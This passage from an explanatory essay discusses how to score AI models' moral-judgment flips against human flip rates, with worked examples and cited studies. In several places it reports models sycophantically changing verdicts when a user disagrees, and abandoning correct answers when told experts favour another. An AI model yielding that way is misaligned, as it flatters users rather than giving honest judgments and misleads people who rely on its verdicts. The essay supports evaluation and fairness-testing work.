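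This problem is likely to be common in clear-cut cases. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside morality in which framing had little or no effect on people with strong attitudes or on options with extreme qualities. She takes this as a reason to expect smaller framing effects on everyday moral issues than on strange dilemmas. A tester therefore can't infer much from a low flip rate in an easy case about what the same edit would do in a harder one.

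People who notice the swap can also hide a bias by giving the same verdict both times, so the wallet protocol compares the groups' first-session verdicts as well.

A shared blind spot is harder to detect. Suppose everyone in a community believes that servants have no right to be paid on time. A tester there writes a pair of cases in which an employer withholds a servant's wages, for a day in one and for six months in the other. Everyone answers "not wrong" to both every time they are asked. They say the length of the delay makes no difference, and they see nothing to reconsider. The pair would pass every check in the pilot, and recruiting more people from the same community wouldn't reveal the mistake.

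Participants from elsewhere might expose the mistake, unless they share it. Recruiting moral philosophers may not solve the problem either. In one dilemma in Demaree-Cotton's review, the order of the cases changed the share of people who judged an act and an omission equally bad. The difference was 11 percentage points among people outside universities and 21 among those with a PhD in ethics.

The tester therefore still has to give a reason for the invariance claim. For the wallet pair, the reason could be that the finder's sex does not change what the owner loses or how badly the finder needs the money.

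## How should a model's flip be scored against the human rate?

The right scoring rule depends on what the score is for. A tester who wants to know whether a model treats people fairly shouldn't excuse its flips because people flip too, but someone using the model to simulate survey participants needs it to flip about as often as real participants do. The same verdicts can make a model look better than people under one rule and worse under another.

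### One set of results, five scores

In this invented example, a tester has 200 paired cases. For each pair, 100 people judge both versions and another 100 judge one version twice. The model judges the same pairs in fresh conversations, with separate runs for the repeats. People's verdicts are fairly stable on half the pairs ("settled") and much less stable on the other half ("contested").

| | All 200 pairs | 100 settled pairs | 100 contested pairs |
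|---|---|---|---|
| People: flip rate across versions | 22% | 8% | 36% |
| People: average repeat flip rate | 15% | 6% | 24% |
| People: excess flip rate | 7 points | 2 points | 12 points |
| Model: flip rate across versions | 12% | 7% | 17% |
| Model: average repeat flip rate | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| Model: excess flip rate | 9 points | 6 points | 12 points |

The 15% is the average of 14% for version A and 16% for version B. The model's repeat flip rate is 3% for each version. Each human rate is a share of respondents, averaged over the pairs to make it comparable with the model's rate, which is a share of pairs.

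The model flips 12% of the time and people flip 22% of the time, so the model does better on raw rates. But 15 of people's 22 points would occur without any edit, compared with only 3 of the model's 12. Subtracting those flips leaves an excess rate of 7 points for people and 9 for the model, so people do slightly better on that measure.

The raw difference of 10 points has a 95% margin of about ±5 points, so the model very probably does flip less often. But the 2-point difference in excess has about the same margin, so the true difference could be anywhere from 3 points in the model's favor to 7 points in people's favor. We therefore can't tell whether the model or people do better on excess.

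These margins treat the 200 pairs as a sample of similar pairs. Margins for these exact pairs alone would be smaller, and more runs of the model would shrink them further. But repeated runs aren't independent, just as several verdicts from one person aren't, so *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites advice to average the answers to each question before calculating the error. If a model gave the same verdicts on all ten runs, treating the 2,000 results as independent would cut the margin on its 12% from ±4.5 to ±1.4 points without adding any information about other pairs.

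Five scoring rules give these results:

| Rule | Model | People, by the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Count every flip as a fault | 12% | 22% |
| Drop the pairs on which people flip | 7% | 8% |
| Weight pairs by human stability | 10.7% | 18.4% |
| Subtract the human excess from the model's | 2 points | 0, by definition |
| Compare the shifts in verdicts | 12 points of mismatch | 0, by definition |

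### Count every flip as a fault

The score is the share of pairs on which the model flips, or 24/200, regardless of how people judge the same pairs. If the finder's sex shouldn't affect the verdict on keeping a lost wallet, a model that condemns the man but not the woman has made a mistake, no matter how many people would make it too.

The rule fails when the invariance claim is false, because it then penalizes the model for responding to a relevant difference. It also penalizes random variation, which accounts for about 3 of the 12 points here. The tester can remove that part by subtracting the model's repeat flip rate.

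A low score doesn't mean that the verdicts are good. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of models trained on their own moral arguments, measures consistency and validity separately. It tests consistency by reversing the order of the options, and validity by checking, for example, whether the model simply sides with the person telling the story.

### Drop the pairs on which people flip

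Here the tester keeps only the pairs whose human flip rate is below a cutoff and calculates the model's flip rate on those. The other pairs are excluded because a pair on which many people flip may be badly written or may vary something relevant. A cutoff of 20% would remove all 100 contested pairs, leaving 7 flips in 100 pairs.

But people may flip because they share a bias. If many people judge a story differently because of a character's race, this rule removes the story from a test for racial bias. A cutoff on the raw flip rate also removes pairs that are merely difficult. On the contested pairs, 24 of the 36 points in the flip rate would occur even if people read the same version twice.

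### Weight pairs by human stability

Instead of removing difficult pairs, the tester can give them less weight. If r is the average human repeat flip rate for a pair, a simple weight is w = 1 − 2r. It equals 1 if nobody changes their verdict on a repeat and 0 if everybody answers at random, since the repeat flip rate is then 50%. With m as the model's flip rate on the pair, the score is

Σwm / Σw

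In the example, the settled pairs have a weight of 0.88 and the contested pairs 0.52. The score is (0.88 × 7% + 0.52 × 17%)/(0.88 + 0.52), or 10.7%.

Because the weight depends only on repeats, this rule doesn't automatically discount a bias that people share. If everyone reliably condemns the man and excuses the woman, the repeat flip rate is zero and the pair keeps its full weight. The pair would also keep its full weight if the finder's sex did matter, so the tester still has to defend the claim that it doesn't.

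Some evidence suggests that models flip where people see two reasonable answers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) examined models that classified how two sentences were related, using three labels. When a change in presentation made a model switch labels, it switched to whichever of the other two labels more people had chosen 87% of the time on one dataset and 92% on another, compared with 50% expected by chance. But these weren't moral questions, and when the model's original answer was wrong, the more popular alternative was usually the correct answer.

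The weights can also be wrong for a particular model, because it may find different cases difficult than people do. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, sampled each model's verdict 21 times on each of 240 short moral stories, then tested whether a user's disagreement made the model change its answer. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where the model's answers had been fairly evenly divided than on those where all 21 had agreed.

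Weighting by the model's own stability would account for this, but it would give unstable models better scores. Either kind of weight also counts close cases least, and those may be the cases where people most want advice.

### Subtract the human excess from the model's

Writing M for the model's flip rates and H for the human ones, the score is

[M(A,B) − (M(A,A) + M(B,B))/2] − [H(A,B) − (H(A,A) + H(B,B))/2]

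In the example this is 9 − 7 = 2 points. This method is useful because each side provides its own control for instability. Huang and Zhang used a similar control, comparing otherwise identical conversations with and without a comment in which the user disagreed. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), the control prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer but gave no argument against it.

The model's repeats, like people's, have to use the same cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two models that chose the better of two answers to a question. Both changed their choice on about 14% of repeats on average, but almost never on many questions and about half the time on others.

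This rule has a serious flaw, because a model that answers every question at random scores better than people. It flips 50% of the time across versions and 50% on repeats, so its excess is zero and its score is −7. The tester should therefore always report the repeat flip rate as well.

The excess also depends on how decisive a respondent is. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) gives the probability of a verdict as σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. θ is how far the respondent leans toward one verdict, and m is how strongly the framing pulls, in one direction for version A and the other for version B. s determines how gradually the verdict changes when the case is nearly balanced. The table uses m = 0.1 in every row.

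| Respondent | "Wrong" on A | "Wrong" on B | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive, balanced case (θ = 0, s = 0.05) | 88% | 12% | 58 points |
| Hesitant, balanced case (θ = 0, s = 0.5) | 55% | 45% | 1 point |
| Decisive, clear case (θ = 0.5, s = 0.05) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0 points |

In the clear case of the tourist's and the pensioner's wallets, the edit has an effect that doesn't show in the verdict. In the worked example, the model's low repeat flip rate suggests that it is more decisive than people, which could explain its higher excess even if the edit affects both equally.

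### Compare the shifts in verdicts

For each pair, the tester calculates the human shift by subtracting the share of people who answer "wrong" on version A from the share on version B. The tester calculates the model's shift the same way, using its answers over many runs, and then takes the absolute difference between the two shifts. The score is the average of these differences across all pairs, so lower is better.

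Suppose the edit shifts people by −2 points on the settled pairs and the model by −5, a mismatch of 3 points. On the contested pairs, people shift by −10 and the model by +11, a mismatch of 21. The average mismatch is 12 points. The rule requires calculating the mismatch pair by pair, which would give at least 12 points because differences in opposite directions no longer cancel.

On the contested pairs, people and the model have the same excess of 12 points, so subtracting one from the other gives zero. But people became more lenient and the model became harsher, and only comparing their shifts shows this difference.

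Some researchers use a correlation instead, as Sauter and Schirmer did to compare models with their survey participants. A correlation shows whether the same cases produce the largest shifts in models and people, but a model that shifted twice as far as people on every pair would still get a perfect score. This problem is realistic, since *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites research on 156 experiments in which models often exaggerated the size of human effects.

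Sampling error also creates mismatches. With 100 people judging each pair and 22% flipping, even a model that matched the population exactly would show a mismatch of nearly 4 points. More fundamentally, the rule rewards copying human prejudice. If people's verdicts shift by 10 points because of the finder's sex, a model that ignores sex gets a mismatch of 10 points, while a model with the same prejudice gets a mismatch of zero.

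### Is a model one person or a crowd?

If 101 people each answer "wrong" to the wallet story 70% of the time, any one of them will flip on 42% of repeats, but the majority verdict will almost always be "wrong". If a model also answers "wrong" on 70% of its runs, two single runs will differ 42% of the time, but the most common answer in 60 runs will hardly ever change. Comparing that most common answer with one person's verdicts will make the model seem far more stable than the person, even though both are equally likely to answer "wrong" on any single try.

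The comparison therefore has to use matching quantities:

| Human measure | Matching model measure |
|---|---|
| How often one person flips | How often two single runs differ |
| Share of people giving a verdict | Share of runs giving it |
| Majority verdict | Most common verdict over many runs |

Researchers disagree about which kind of comparison to make. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models, like people, should be studied in populations of a suitable size, and provides a tool for doing so. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against treating repeated answers from one model as answers from independent participants.

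For flip rates, it makes more sense to treat the model as one respondent than as a crowd. A thousand runs give a precise estimate of that model's probabilities, but they aren't equivalent to answers from a thousand people. Treating the model as a crowd is useful for testing whether its answers vary the way a population's do.

### What a single flip rate hides

Sauter and Schirmer's three measures are the shift in a model's probability of choosing an action, the share of scenarios in which its most frequent answer changes, and the share of near-even scenarios, in which its probability is close to 50% before the edit. These invented results for a single pair show why all three are useful:

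| "Wrong" on A | "Wrong" on B | Shift | Does the most frequent answer change? | Chance that single runs on A and B differ | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 48% | −4 points | Yes | 50% | 0.2 points |
| 95% | 55% | −40 points | No | 46% | 16 points |
| 90% | 10% | −80 points | Yes | 82% | 64 points |

As with the study's combined human respondent, a tiny shift across 50% counts as a flip, but a much larger shift that stays on one side doesn't. The share of scenarios with near-even verdicts helps show how many flips might come from such tiny shifts. In the study, models with more near-even scenarios generally flipped more. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few such scenarios but still flipped often after some types of edit, so indecision is a less likely explanation for their flips.

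Refusals can distort these measures. When a model never gave a valid answer to a scenario in one of the three question formats, Sauter and Schirmer entered 50% for that format. A model that refuses to answer can therefore look undecided, so the tester should report refusals separately.

A flip rate also doesn't measure the direction of the change. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups to save from death, then added a short cue favoring one group or the other, such as a user's stated preference for saving the young or for saving the old. The researchers ran similar tests on two existing benchmarks. The cues shifted choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while repeating the original question shifted them by only 1 to 2.5 points.

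In 44% of the rescue conditions where a model had shown no clear preference, the model was significantly easier to push toward one group than the other. A test using only one of the two cues would miss this difference. About 18% of the significant effects in the rescue task went in the opposite direction to the cue.

Some flips may be improvements. In questions about negative traits and wealth, the models tended to associate those traits with poorer people, and it was easier to push them away from that stereotype than to reinforce it. Counting every flip as a fault would penalize a move away from the stereotype as much as a move toward it.

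Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tried to separate good flips from bad ones. They told nine models that experts, or most people, favored a particular answer. The models corrected 36.8% of their wrong moral answers when the favored answer matched the benchmark's, and abandoned 37.1% of their right ones when it didn't. On factual questions, the rates were 40.2% and 31.8%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models couldn't distinguish helpful pressure from harmful pressure on moral questions.

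However, before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing between two options. A model whose verdicts are unrelated to the benchmark's labels should follow pressure equally often in both directions, however good or bad its moral judgment is. The result is therefore weak evidence about moral discernment, though it is still a good reason to report the two directions separately.

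Biases can also cancel each other out, so a test that only allows "yes" and "no" as answers can miss them. Huang found that GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, showed almost no bias when he reversed yes/no questions such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". When he replaced "yes" and "no" with letters and balanced their order, the model strongly preferred the affirmative answer to either question, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible preference.

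When the correct verdicts on A and B differ, a low flip rate can hide a model's failure to distinguish the two cases well. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotional content to groups of similar reasonable and unreasonable claims. Negative emotion reversed the models' ratings in 4–20% of groups, so that the unreasonable claim rated higher. But it narrowed the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims in 30–58% of groups, and counting only reversals would miss most of these cases.

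If the respondent can decline to choose, the tester should also count changes to or from that option separately. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) distinguishes switching between two options from moving into or out of "none". For the wallet story, changing from "can't say" to "wrong" is different from changing from "not wrong" to "wrong".

### Should people be the standard?

The best argument for using people as the standard is that a test can be unfair. If people keep changing their verdicts on a story, the story may be ambiguous, and perfect consistency on it may have little to do with good judgment. The human rate is also useful when a model might replace human reviewers. A model that flips on 12% of cases may still be an improvement if the reviewers flip on 22%.

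The main objection to subtracting the human excess flip rate is that people can be biased. If their excess is 7 points because they judge men more harshly than women, a model with the same bias scores zero, even though its verdicts are unfair to men.

A model's bias can also have wider effects than the biases of human reviewers, which may offset each other. Suppose 1,000 reviewers judge 100 cases each, and half the reviewers are harsher on men while the other half are equally harsh on women. Some people get unfair verdicts, but neither sex is worse off overall. If one model with an equally strong bias against men judges all 100,000 cases, it tilts every borderline case the same way. A man who asks the same model for a second opinion will probably meet the same bias again.

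This objection is weaker if the reviewers already share a prejudice, since replacing them with an equally prejudiced model may not change the overall result much. It may also be easier to correct one model than to retrain 1,000 reviewers. But someone has to find the bias first, and subtracting the human rate from the model's score makes that harder.

The human standard isn't necessarily more lenient, either. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) says it is unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than people. The answer may depend on the edit, so a comparison from one test shouldn't set the allowed flip rate for another.

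Sauter and Schirmer write that a model facing a moral dilemma could aim to decline to answer, to apply rules consistently, or to respond to circumstances as people do. They suggest that a legal system might need to keep strictly to rules, while a personal assistant might need to respond to relationships and emotions. If developers choose the last aim, they also have to decide whose responses the model should copy.

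The human flip rate is most useful as a reason to re-examine the pair. If re-examination confirms that both cases should get the same verdict, the model shouldn't get credit for making the same mistake as people.

### Which rule for which purpose?

The tester should use the human excess flip rate, not the raw rate, to flag pairs for review, and should not delete flagged pairs automatically. Answers to the pilot's follow-up questions can then help explain the flips.

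Subtracting the human excess doesn't change how models rank if they all judge the same pairs. If the human excess is 7 points, models with excess rates of 9 and 11 points score 2 and 4, still 2 points apart. The tester can therefore compare the models' own excess rates and repeat flip rates. The tester can also weight each pair by how stable human verdicts on it are, to check whether the ranking depends on contested pairs.

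The comparison should also include several kinds of edit, because which model seems easier to influence depends on what the user says. In Huang and Zhang's study, a user's opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38 points, while a mild challenge that didn't state an opposing verdict raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposing opinion raised the rate by 13 points and the mild challenge raised it by 22.

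When a test is meant to judge fairness, every flip that the varied feature causes is a fault once the tester has defended the claim that the feature should not change the verdict. The tester should therefore report the model's excess flip rate and net shift without adjusting them for the human rate. In the worked example, the relevant excess is the model's 9 points, not its 2-point difference from people.

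Copying a human bias counts as success only when the model is meant to simulate people. In that case, the tester should compare the model's shifts with human shifts in both size and direction, and check that its verdicts vary as much as people's do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit, running each model as many times as there were human judgments. For the best individual models, the share of verdicts calling an act acceptable differed from the human share by about 25 percentage points on average.

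The models matched people closely on dilemmas where people agreed, but the gap rose to about 34 points for the GPT models on the most divisive dilemmas, where models often gave the same verdict nearly every time. With about 32 judgments per dilemma, sampling error alone would produce a gap of roughly 10 points on an evenly divided dilemma, even for a model that matched people exactly, so most of the mismatch was probably real.

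Matching the spread of human verdicts isn't enough to simulate individuals, because a divided population may consist of people with settled views. To simulate those people, a researcher would need to create separate simulated participants and check that each usually gives the same verdict when asked again.
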